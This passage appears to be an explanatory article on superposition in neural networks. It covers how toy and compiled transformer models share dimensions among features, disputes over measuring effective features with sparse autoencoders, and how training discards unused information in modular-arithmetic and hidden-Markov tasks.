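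A network can also waste capacity. For example, two directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart in a plane have a capacity of 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total, compared with the total of 2 they would have at right angles.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the feature's true value and its linear reading, wᵢ · h. This does not hold for correlated features. For example, the three mutually exclusive features at 120 degrees each have a capacity of 2/3, even though a linear formula recovers them exactly. A capacity below 1 means that a feature's direction overlaps with others, but the network may not have lost any information.

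### How training divides capacity

Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that the network can divide its total capacity among features in any way. Scherlis and colleagues show that, at the lowest loss, extra capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one of them to another. A feature gets a full dimension if its rate is still above this common rate when it has one. It gets no capacity if its rate is below the common rate even when it has none.

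Giving a feature a fraction of a dimension is optimal only when returns diminish, meaning each addition to its capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before. When returns increase, giving one feature the whole dimension always lowers the loss more than splitting it between two, so every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues worked out a small model by hand. Its task is to compute the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and k is the average of xᵢ⁴ (the kurtosis), which grows as the features become sparser. The expected loss is

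(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum penalises giving features the wrong strength, and the second penalises overlap. As k grows, the first sum outweighs the second, and overlap becomes relatively cheap. Returns diminish only if k is above 3. For features that are zero except with probability p, and otherwise fall evenly between two opposite values, k = 9/(5p), so sharing can be optimal only if they are active less than 60% of the time. In that case the best capacity is

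Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is the number that makes the total equal the number of neurons. For four features with importances 16, 5, 5 and 1 and two neurons, the solution gives the following capacities.

| Importance | Active 80% of the time | Active 20% | Active 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

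The claim that less important features share dimensions fits this model well. The most important feature never shares its dimension, the middle two share when they are rare enough, and the least important one goes from having no dimension to having a small fraction of one. In the first column, though, one of the two features with importance 5 gets a full dimension and the other gets none.

The slogan is less accurate for other networks. Scherlis and colleagues compared their model, which computes with its features, to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which only stores them. In both models, frequent features each got a full dimension or none, while rare features shared dimensions. But in the storage model with six features and three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even if it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. In the computing model of the same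 size, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others always had a full dimension.

An important feature can end up sharing a dimension even in the smallest case, where there are two on/off features and only one dimension. If their importances are 100 and 1, sharing gives the lowest expected loss whenever each feature is active in fewer than 1 in 101 inputs.

### Groups of overlapping features

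Capacity also limits how the overlaps can be arranged. If the total capacity equals the number of dimensions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality above is an equality for every feature, so each Fwᵢ is a multiple of wᵢ and each direction is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so the features fall into separate groups and interfere only within them. *Spectral Superposition* proves this and adds that the directions in each group are spread evenly over the space they occupy. Scherlis and colleagues had already found the same block structure in 2022.

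*Spectral Superposition* illustrates the theorem with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The triangle's eigenvalue is 3/2 and the pair's is 2. When all lengths equal 1, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by its group's eigenvalue, which again gives 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair. Someone given the five directions rotated and in random order could still find the two groups from F.

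Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks, each with 1,024 equally important features and 16 to 512 dimensions, at different levels of sparsity. The total capacity was close to the number of dimensions in all of them. It fell slightly below that number when the features were very sparse, and a few features then spread over several groups.

The theorem is of limited use for understanding compressed algorithms. The evidence that networks use all their capacity comes only from toy models. The theorem also allows arrangements with very little structure. If the rows of W are at right angles to each other and of equal length, but otherwise random, the total capacity is exactly m and all the features form one large group, within which any two may overlap. When there are several groups, the theorem does not determine which features share a group. That depends largely on which features are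 active together.

### Features that are never or always active together

Interference between features does harm when they are active at the same time. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one feature in its own dimension and two in an opposed pair. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the ReLU readout returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the feature with the highest true value appears weaker than the one with the lowest. Cui and colleagues rule out such errors by assuming that the features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. Mutually exclusive features meet this condition however often each is active.

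Features that are never active together can share very few dimensions. Suppose exactly one of k on/off features is on at a time, and their directions are spaced evenly around a circle. A readout with a suitable negative bias returns 1 for the active feature and 0 for all the others, so in theory two dimensions are enough for any number of features. However, the readout is sensitive to error when k is large, because neighbouring directions are nearly parallel and the network has to magnify the small difference between them. The squared length of each direction has to be about 1.4 for five features but about 507 for 100, and even slight interference from elsewhere would then corrupt the readout.

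Features that are always active together interfere whenever their directions overlap, so the toy networks represented them at right angles where possible. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network with ten dimensions two sets of ten features, with all the features in a set active at the same time. The directions within each set were almost at right angles, so the overlap was between features from different sets.

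How often features were active again mattered when dimensions were scarcer. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on three pairs of features, where the two features in a pair were active together but had independent values. When the features were active less than about 5% of the time, the network represented all six separately, with the two features in each pair in adjacent directions. As the features became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another, and from about 25% each pair shared a single direction.

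Two features can often be active together without being correlated. For example, if two independent features are each active on half of inputs, both are active on a quarter of them. Two features that are active only on the same 1% of inputs are perfectly correlated, but they are active together far less often. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that frequent joint activity, rather than correlation, causes sparse autoencoders to mix features. That result concerns the directions a sparse autoencoder learns, so it may not apply to how a network arranges its own features.

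In networks that store features, correlations between features seem to affect how they are arranged. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle with correlated features next to each other, so interference between active features made them easier to read out. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposed pairs instead, and the network relied on the ReLU to remove interference. With 12, each feature had its own dimension. The features were the same each time, so the change came from the number of dimensions.

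Prieto and colleagues explain the circular arrangement partly by the size of the weights. To store n features separately enough for a ReLU to filter out the interference, a model needs directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly n. If the correlations confine the data to a space of m dimensions, the squared weights need only add up to m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the circular arrangement.

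Both mechanisms appeared in networks trained on words from Wikipedia. One network reconstructed "Beatles" poorly when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. Measuring the importance of each feature separately would miss this effect of context.

### Position features and computed variables

These four influences affect the features of `frac_prevs` in different ways.

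| Features | Does the program need them? | Active together at one token? | Repeated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | No | Never | Irrelevant to the output |
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | Yes, to select earlier tokens | Never | One follows from the others, `tokens:bos` and `one` |
| `tokens:x` and `is_x` | Yes, at different steps | At every "x", once MLP 1 has run | Identical once MLP 1 has run |

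Only the unused letters behave as importance alone would predict, and the network drops them instead of putting them into superposition. This fits the allocation rule, because extra capacity for a feature the program does not use does not lower the loss.

The position features overlap even though the program needs them. Mutual exclusion and repeated information explain this overlap better than importance does. In the lossless six-dimensional arrangement with `tokens:bos` and `one`, each feature has a capacity of 6/7. Packing the features more tightly, as on the circle, would require a ReLU or similar function to clean up the readings, and the compressed network has no such function between the residual stream and the frozen layers.

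Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for overlapping features that a linear decoder can recover within a stated tolerance. They found it among the months of the year, where a linear decoder accounted for 98% of the variance. The position features in six dimensions also meet this definition, but they are linearly redundant, so the network stores no more independent features than it has dimensions.

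A trained network may also avoid the issue by storing position as a number. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that hold a value. To study the second kind, they trained a small network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another. Its embeddings represented the cities' coordinates and so formed a map. When they kept only the embedding directions for the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and when they removed those directions, it fell to 22%. For this task the network mostly needs two numbers per city, although one could also label the 1,000 cities as 1,000 overlapping features. The sorting network of Lindner and colleagues seems to have made a similar change when it stored `target_pos` in one dimension.

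The program depends on both `tokens:x` and `is_x`, so their overlap is harder to reconcile with the slogan, but a partial overlap takes little capacity from either. If their directions each have a squared length of 0.8 and a dot product of 0.2, and overlap with nothing else, each has a capacity of 0.94. MLP 1 then reads `tokens:x` as 0.8 instead of 1, which it may tolerate, and later readings are exact.

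In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, the values of the paired features varied independently, so the network lost the difference between them when it merged them. Here, `tokens:x` and `is_x` do not differ once MLP 1 has run, and no later layer needs `tokens:x`. The two need to be separate only for the earlier steps. In a multi-step algorithm, how much two features can share dimensions may therefore depend on when each is in use. The toy model cannot show this because it has no sequence of steps.

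"Less important features go into superposition" is therefore a fair rule of thumb for independent features of similar sparsity. But most features in a compiled program are not independent, and applying the rule to them can lead to the wrong cause.

### Overlap by accident

All these explanations assume that features overlap because the network gains something from it. Lecomte and colleagues objected that neurons can come to respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity. According to Cui and colleagues' summary of the result, penalties that favour sparse activations, or noise in the neurons, can cause it. It begins with the random starting weights. If each of 100 features starts out strongest on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron by chance, and training may strengthen the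 overlap instead of undoing it.

The objection applies most directly to neurons, since the residual stream has no special coordinates on which two features could coincide. But two feature directions in a compressed transformer can still happen to overlap at the start of training. Lindner and colleagues' loss compares layer outputs, so it does not penalize an overlap that leaves those outputs unchanged. Training can also get stuck in a worse arrangement of features, which is why Elhage and colleagues often had to train a toy network several times and keep the best result.

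Repeating the training from different starting weights can help show whether features overlap by chance. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares networks that stored 6, 30 or 90 class features in a third as many dimensions. The researchers trained ten networks for each setting and measured how consistently the same features overlapped, with 1 meaning full agreement. The average was about 0.17 when the features were uncorrelated, between 0.25 and 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations ran through the whole set. Without correlations, lack of room may force some features to overlap, but chance mostly determines which ones.

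A second test is to vary the number of dimensions, since overlap caused by having too few should disappear as more are added. In the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the months moved closer to right angles with each other as the number of dimensions grew, while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern and needed more dimensions to separate. A single overlap matrix, like the one for `frac_prevs` with eight dimensions, is not enough to distinguish accidental overlap from overlap that the program or the shortage of dimensions would produce every time.

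## Whether compressed algorithms hold more features than dimensions

The overlaps in the compressed `frac_prevs` network do not show whether a compressed algorithm can hold more independent features than it has dimensions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (December 2025), Leonard Bereska and three colleagues compressed Tracr models that reverse and sort lists, trained other transformers on the same tasks from scratch, and estimated how many features each network held. As they removed dimensions, the ratio of estimated features to dimensions rose to about 1 but no higher, and they concluded that these tasks resist superposition. Lindner and colleagues had concluded the opposite about their own compressed models. Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams counted different things.

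### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no list of them in advance. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. For a vector h with N dimensions, their version computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Eᵀz,

where the rows of E are the dictionary directions, z holds the amount of each one, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

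|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The second term puts a price on activation, so the SAE describes each vector with few directions, and λ sets the price.

The team then runs many inputs through the SAE and adds up how strongly each direction was active. Direction i's share of the total is pᵢ. From these shares they compute the entropy and its exponential,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ and F = exp(H).

F is the number of effective features. It equals k when k directions have equal shares and is lower when the shares are unequal. The team divides F by the number of dimensions, N, to get ψ = F/N, and defines superposition as ψ above 1.

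Suppose four directions have total activations of 40, 40, 10 and 10, and the rest are never active. The shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is 1.19 and F is 3.3. ψ is then 0.82 in a layer with four dimensions and 1.65 in a layer with two.

To test the measure, the team trained 100 toy networks at many levels of sparsity. The networks were of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, each with 20 features and five dimensions. The team calculated a reference value of ψ for each network from its weights, then estimated ψ using only an SAE trained on 10,000 activation vectors. The two values correlated at 0.94. An alternative measure based on the size of the SAE's weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4.

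A correlation of 0.94 shows that the estimate rises and falls with the reference value. However, the conclusion about algorithms depends on an estimate of 1 meaning exactly one feature per dimension. The correlation does not show this, because it would be the same if every estimate were 20% too low.

### Results for reversal and sorting

The reversal program in DeepMind's library of Tracr examples first computes the length of the list. For each position, it then subtracts that position and 1 from the length to get the position to copy from. In a list of three, position 0 copies from position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2.

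Bereska and colleagues compiled the programs for the numbers 1 to 5 and lists of up to five items. Like Lindner and colleagues, they compressed the residual stream with one learned matrix W, but they added a ReLU, so a layer receives ReLU(WᵀWx) instead of WᵀWx. They trained SAEs with 100 dictionary directions on the stream after the final layer.

The uncompressed reversal model had 45 dimensions and about 12 effective features, so ψ, the ratio of effective features to dimensions, was about 0.3. As the team removed dimensions, ψ rose towards 1. Once there were about as many dimensions as effective features, further compression reduced both together, so ψ stayed at about 1 while performance got worse and then collapsed. The sorting model showed the same pattern, with about ten effective features.

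Transformers trained from scratch converged to the same two numbers, 12 and 10. This is some of the best evidence in the paper because it suggests that the numbers reflect the tasks and not how Tracr compiles programs.

The measure can return values far above 1 for a transformer. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the team counted about 5,600 effective features in an MLP layer whose output has 512 dimensions, though a figure caption in the same paper gives about 10,000. They used much larger dictionaries there than for the algorithms, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the result for algorithms is not simply due to a ceiling in the formula.

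### Redundancy in the 45 dimensions

The drop from 45 dimensions to about 12 does not require superposition. Applying Tracr's encoding rules to the library program gives 45 dimensions, the same number the team reported.

| Variable | Labelled dimensions | In use when every list has five items |
|---|---|---|
| Token, including `bos` and padding | 7 | 6 |
| Position | 5 | 5 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Length, and the fraction used to compute it | 7 | 2 |
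| `opp_idx` (length minus position) | 10 | 5 |
| `opp_idx-1` | 10 | 5 |
| Reversed output | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 29 |

Many of the labels never apply, because Tracr uses simple heuristics to work out which values a variable can take, and these may include impossible ones. For example, it reserves a dimension for `opp_idx` = −4, although an item's position never exceeds the length of its list.

The 29 labels in use are also redundant. `opp_idx-1` only relabels `opp_idx`. In lists of five items, both follow from the position, and the length is constant. The values of each one-hot variable also add up to 1 at every item. Without these redundancies, the finished stream can vary in 14 independent ways, so 14 dimensions can hold it without loss. With lists of every length from one to five, the number is 21.

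Sorting may be even simpler. If every list contains the numbers 1 to 5 once each, the sorted list is always the same. Each token then determines its own target position, each position determines its output, and the finished stream varies in ten independent ways. The team reported the vocabulary and maximum length but not how they sampled the lists, so these counts only illustrate how much redundancy to expect.

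The counts are close enough to suggest that much of the early compression removed redundancy, although F does not count independent variables and so need not equal 14 or 10. The dispute is about what happens once there are fewer dimensions than independent features.

### Overlapping directions and effective features

Lindner and colleagues looked at which directions overlap, while Bereska and colleagues weighted SAE directions by how active they are. The two methods can give different answers for the same layer, as three cases show. All three cases assume an SAE that finds exactly the right directions.

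| Contents of the layer | N | F | ψ | More independent features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three equally common values, with directions at 120 degrees | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | No |
| Five independent features, two with 48% of the activation each and three sharing the other 4% | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Two independent features at right angles, with 90% and 10% of the activation | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | No |

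In the first case, ψ is above 1 because the third value can be computed linearly from the other two. In the second, five features share three dimensions, but ψ is below 1 because three of the features are rarely or weakly active. The toy model puts rare features into superposition most readily, and an entropy measure gives them the least weight.

The third case shows a problem with the interpretation of F. Bereska and colleagues cite Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns how far a message can be compressed, and describe F as the minimum number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. Here F is 1.4, but no linear arrangement can hold two independent quantities in fewer than two dimensions without loss. The theorem concerns symbols drawn one at a time from a distribution, whereas a layer holds several features at once, each with its own value. Bereska and colleagues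 do call F a proxy for a representation's complexity, not a literal count of features.

The compressed `frac_prevs` network shows how both teams could be right. With eight dimensions, its position features overlap. An SAE trained on the finished stream would probably find about eight directions: one for each of the five positions, one for `bos`, one for "x" and one for the running fraction. It would not need separate directions for `tokens:x` and `is_x`, because by then they are always active together, and it could fold the constant into the position directions. F would then be at most eight and ψ at most 1, but the overlap matrix would still show overlapping position features.

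The network with six dimensions is a better test. It solves the task about as well as the original. If it still represents the same eight directions about equally strongly, ψ would be about 1.3. Neither team has published this measurement.

### Rare values and constant variables

Bereska and colleagues suggest that algorithms resist superposition because their features are not sparse. They argue that the toy model requires most features to be inactive on most inputs, whereas operations on sequences need consistent patterns of activity. They call this explanation likely but do not report how sparse the features were.

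The explanation fits one-hot features poorly. In full-length lists, each of the five position features is inactive for at least about 80% of items. At that level of sparsity, the networks of Elhage and colleagues stored four features in two dimensions as opposed pairs. Those features were independent, so they were sometimes active together and interfered. Position features are never active together, which makes conditions for sharing dimensions even better.

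In this case, the ReLU in the newer compression lets two opposed position features share a dimension, because it removes the negative readings between them. Five position features therefore fit into three dimensions, as two opposed pairs and a single feature, and all five can be read exactly. For this variable alone, ψ would be 5/3.

A lack of sparsity may explain why different variables are kept apart, but it does not explain why the values of a single variable would not share dimensions. Each value is rare, but every item has one token, one position and one output, so all three variables are always active. If a token direction overlaps with a position direction, they interfere whenever that token is in that position. Two position directions can overlap without interfering, provided that the ReLU removes the negative readings.

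Intermediate results may also lower ψ. `opp_idx` and `opp_idx-1` have separate labels because different layers read them, and a compressed network may keep them partly separate. By the final layer they are always active together, so an SAE can describe both with one direction. They then count as one feature in F, although they take up more room than one direction. For the same reason, measuring only the final layer reveals little about how tightly a network packs its results halfway through the algorithm.

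### Differences between the two compressions

The two teams compressed their models in different ways, but the most obvious difference, the ReLU in the 2025 experiment, would suggest the opposite results. A ReLU makes interference between features less harmful, so superposition should have been easier in that experiment than in the 2023 one.

The loss function matters as well. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and a co-author, Phil, argue that squared error gives a network with a linear readout no reason to prefer superposition, even if only one feature is active at a time. Take three such features in two dimensions. If the network drops one, the expected squared error is 1/3, because that feature is active a third of the time. If it places them at 120 degrees and scales the readings by 2/3, the active feature reads 2/3 and the other two read −1/3. The error is then 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9,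 which is again 1/3. (If the readout may add a constant, both arrangements are exact, since the third feature follows from the other two.)

They also trained small linear networks with four losses. When one feature was active at a time, every loss except squared error produced a clear pattern of directions. They acknowledge that their general argument is incomplete because it relies on particular arrangements and small cases.

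This result is relevant to the 2023 experiment, which compared layer outputs by squared error and had no ReLU at the readout. Several arrangements of the position features may have been equally good in that experiment, and the one in the published overlap matrix may depend partly on the starting weights. This does not explain the 2025 result, because with a ReLU after the readout, the three directions at 120 degrees have no error, so squared error favours them over dropping a feature.

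Other differences may have worked against superposition in 2025. Bereska and colleagues gave the layer-matching term a weight of 1 and the final answer a weight of 0.01, whereas Lindner and colleagues weighted the two equally. The newer compression was therefore trained mostly to reproduce the original activations, so it benefited less from errors that left the answer intact. Its training lasted at most 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and stopped early if accuracy reached 100%, so a network that sorted correctly could not continue rearranging its features.

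According to their appendix, the team took activations from compressed models that had reached perfect accuracy. They define superposition as lossy compression, but requiring perfect accuracy would leave out a network that packed its features more tightly and got a few answers wrong as a result.

The programs also differ. `frac_prevs` can ignore three of its four letters, and it needs position only to decide which items come earlier. Reversal has to preserve every token and match exact positions, so it has fewer features to drop and tolerates less error. Even if both teams had used the same compression and measure, they might have found superposition in one program and not the other.

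### Sensitivity to the autoencoder

The value of F depends on the SAE. Bereska and colleagues examined this with networks that solve parity problems. Each input names one of three tasks, and the network must determine whether an odd number of that task's four bits are 1. For a network with 64 hidden neurons, they varied the SAE's dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty λ was 0.1 or more. At λ = 0.01, F kept growing because the SAE split single features into several finer ones. At λ = 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

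For the compressed algorithms they used λ = 0.1, the lowest tested value at which the parity count levelled off. They kept the dictionary at 100 directions throughout, which is about twice the number of dimensions in the uncompressed reversal model but more than eight times the number in a 12-dimensional model. They recommend comparing F only between networks measured under identical settings, since changing the settings shifts every count.

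Yet the claim that ψ stops at 1 relies on an absolute value. The team argues that absolute counts may be meaningful in such constrained tasks, because F followed N closely and performance fell once N dropped below the boundary. They had hoped to use the compiled models to test the measure at different levels of superposition. When no superposition appeared, they took the match between F and N as indirect evidence that the measure works. But they also use this match as evidence that superposition is absent, and it cannot support both conclusions without an independent check.

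Their dropout experiment shows another reason why a low ψ is hard to interpret. In parity networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, F fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to half, and it fell most in narrow networks. If dropout leads a network to copy features across several neurons, one might expect the measured superposition to rise, since each neuron then responds to more features.

The team proposes that the copies take up room, so the network drops less essential features. Each neuron may then respond to more features while the layer as a whole holds fewer. But accuracy fell along with F, so part of the decline in F may reflect networks that had learned the task less well. If the team's explanation is right, a layer can be full while its ψ is well below 1.

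### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would count features without relying on an SAE, since compiled models come with labels. Researchers could compress `frac_prevs` and reversal to a range of sizes, including some below the number of independent features the program needs. At each depth, they would train two new readouts, one linear and one with a ReLU, to recover those features from the residual stream, then test them on unseen inputs. New readouts are needed because a compressed network may change its encoding, as the sorting network seems to have done with `target_pos`.

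For `frac_prevs`, the critical size is six dimensions. If the readouts recover all five positions, the running fraction and "x" with little error, the network holds seven independent features in six dimensions, and Lindner and colleagues are right about superposition. If the network has merged some positions or replaced them with a number, it uses a smaller representation, and Bereska and colleagues' conclusion would hold for this program. To test whether the network uses each recovered feature, researchers could remove it from the stream and check whether the answer changes.

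The same models could test the sparsity explanation. Enlarging the vocabulary makes each value rarer, but every list position still holds a token. Filling most of each list with blanks, which the program skips, makes whole variables inactive most of the time. If superposition appears only with blanks, the density of variables was preventing it. If a larger vocabulary is enough to produce superposition, the rarity of individual values matters more. Running each version with and without the ReLU, under the same loss, would separate these effects from the differences in setup.

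The SAE measure itself needs to be checked. Researchers could write W by hand so that five positions occupy three dimensions in opposed pairs, and see whether the measure gives 5/3 for that part of the stream. They could also apply it to random vectors with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. If F is close to N for those vectors too, then finding F close to N in the compressed algorithms is not evidence that the tasks resist superposition.

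## What training and pruning remove

When Lindner and colleagues compressed `frac_prevs`, their projection dropped the letters that the program never checks. But they had forced the network into fewer dimensions and trained the projection on that one program. Ordinary training puts less pressure on a network to discard information, because the residual stream keeps its full width and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, often with a small penalty on large weights. Whether the network still discards unneeded information depends on what "unneeded" means.

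Some features are useless throughout the task, like the unused letters. Others are useful for only part of a sequence, such as information about an opening bracket, which is no longer needed once the bracket is closed. Still others matter only for a different task. For example, a model used only for Python does not need French grammar. The evidence suggests that training with a penalty on weights removes most of what is useless throughout, but can leave information in place after it is no longer needed. Training on many tasks does not push a network to lose its ability to do any of them, so removing one takes further training or pruning (deleting weights, neurons or other components).

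### Frequencies in modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and worked out the learned algorithm from the weights. Their main network has one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons. It receives the two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign.

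The obvious way to represent the numbers 0 to 112 is with 113 one-hot features, and the stream is wide enough to give each its own dimension. The trained network instead placed the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represented the number a by the pair

cos(2πka/113), sin(2πka/113).

These are Fourier features. Adding 1 to a moves it k steps around a circle of 113 evenly spaced points.

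There are 56 distinct frequencies, k = 1 to 56, because k = 0 gives a constant and 113 − k gives the same cosine as k and the same sine with the opposite sign. The 56 cosines, the 56 sines and the constant make 113 quantities, which a linear formula turns into the 113 one-hot features. A network that kept all 56 frequencies would therefore have the one-hot encoding in another form.

Nanda and colleagues found only six frequencies of any significant size in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers combine the circles using the identity

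cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine, where w = 2πk/113. The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Every cosine in the sum is 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency would be enough in principle because 113 is prime, so every frequency puts the 113 numbers at different points on its circle. But the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. With the network's five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. Using all 56 frequencies would widen the gap to 56 against −1/2, but each additional frequency needs its own weights.

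Nanda and colleagues checked which frequencies the network relied on by removing them from its outputs one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the already tiny loss fell by 70%, so traces of the other frequencies had survived training and slightly worsened the answers. The sixth frequency in the embedding, which later layers hardly used, is another leftover.

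The network thus dropped most of the available features even though it had room for all of them. It represents 113 labelled numbers in about a dozen dimensions, but this is not a clear case of superposition, because each position holds exactly one number and the cosines and sines, if counted as the features, do not outnumber the dimensions.

### Grokking and clean-up

The network reached this arrangement late in training. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose to almost 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

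To track when the network stopped relying on memorised answers, Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from its outputs and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers. It rose between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, so the network was already shifting to the Fourier algorithm, though its results on new pairs had not improved. From 9,400 to 14,000, the total size of the weights dropped sharply, the embedding became concentrated in a few frequencies, and results on new pairs suddenly improved. They call this last phase clean-up because the network already had the algorithm and was losing its memorised answers.

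"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" attributes the removal of memorised answers to weight decay, which shrinks every weight that training on the loss does not keep restoring. Memorising takes larger weights than the Fourier algorithm does, and once the algorithm gives the right answers, training no longer restores the weights used for memorising. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay. It did not happen at all without weight decay or other regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions), so lowering the loss was not enough to remove the memorised answers in these networks.

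Most of the unused frequencies may never have grown large in the first place, which would have left training little to remove. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition in which one frequency pulls ahead exponentially while the others grow slowly, and weight decay makes the mix of frequencies sparser.

### Multiplication and counts of dimensions

Multiplication gives similar results, but only when researchers look for the right features. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, which would mean they discard nothing. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the architecture of Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113 and saw the same dense pattern with the numbers in their usual order. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers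 adds their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which equals 17 modulo 113.

After Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, four of the 56 frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons each responded mainly to one frequency. Networks trained with ten different primes had four to seven key frequencies. About 80% of the networks trained from different starting weights used this mechanism.

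The embedding also fills few dimensions. Nguyen measured an effective rank of 10.3 out of a possible 112. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the data occupies, counting weaker ones only in part. The four frequencies need only seven dimensions, two for each of three frequencies and one for the fourth, which alternates between 1 and −1. The embedding therefore probably contains some other variation.

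In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165. Because 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, some products lose information. For example, 5 × 1 and 5 × 34 both equal 5 modulo 165. The researchers sorted the numbers into eight classes by greatest common divisor with 165 and analysed each class separately. For the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, 8 of 79 frequencies accounted for 97% of the variance. Across the classes, fewer than 20% of the principal components explained over 95% of the variance in the embedding, and substantially more were needed for random sets of numbers of the same size. Chen and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, since they did not remove any of these features to see whether the answers changed.

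In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues trained an MLP on addition modulo 53 and tracked its effective features, an entropy-based count of the directions in use. The count dropped sharply around epoch 60, just as the network began to generalise. They interpret this as a change from many overlapping features for memorised answers to a compact set for the rule. The result does not show what happens in a transformer's residual stream, which an MLP lacks. A lower count also does not necessarily mean that any features have disappeared.

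*Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, an undergraduate thesis (Kang, 2026), studied transformers during grokking on modular addition. The residual stream became compressed much more in late layers than in early ones. When Kang froze the first layer's weights, the network still learned to generalise, and the compression moved to later layers. The thesis measured compression by effective rank, which counts dimensions rather than features, but the result suggests that the discarding does not depend on one particular layer.

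### Information that has expired

As a transformer reads a sequence, some information also matters at first but not later. Researchers can study this precisely with hidden Markov models, which generate sequences by moving at random between hidden states. The current state determines the probability of each token. Someone who sees only the tokens cannot know the state for certain, but can assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities, called the belief state, contain all the information that past tokens provide about future ones.

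Suppose a source starts in state A or B with equal probability, and produces a 1 with probability 90% in A and 50% in B. After a 1, the probability that it started in A is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. After a 0, it is about 17%. If the source then picks a new state at random, the first token no longer helps predict later ones, and an ideal predictor could discard it.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and found that a linear map could recover the belief state from the residual stream. A predictor that stored as little as possible would keep only the belief state. An informal experiment, described in a forum post in August 2026, tested whether a transformer does this. The sequences depended for a time on a random "coin", which then stopped affecting any later tokens. The author expected the transformer to drop the coin's value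 at that point, but could still read it from the residual stream long afterwards.

Removing the direction that distinguished the coin's two outcomes tested whether the value was still useful. This raised the loss sharply while the coin still mattered, but made no difference to the predictions after the coin had expired.

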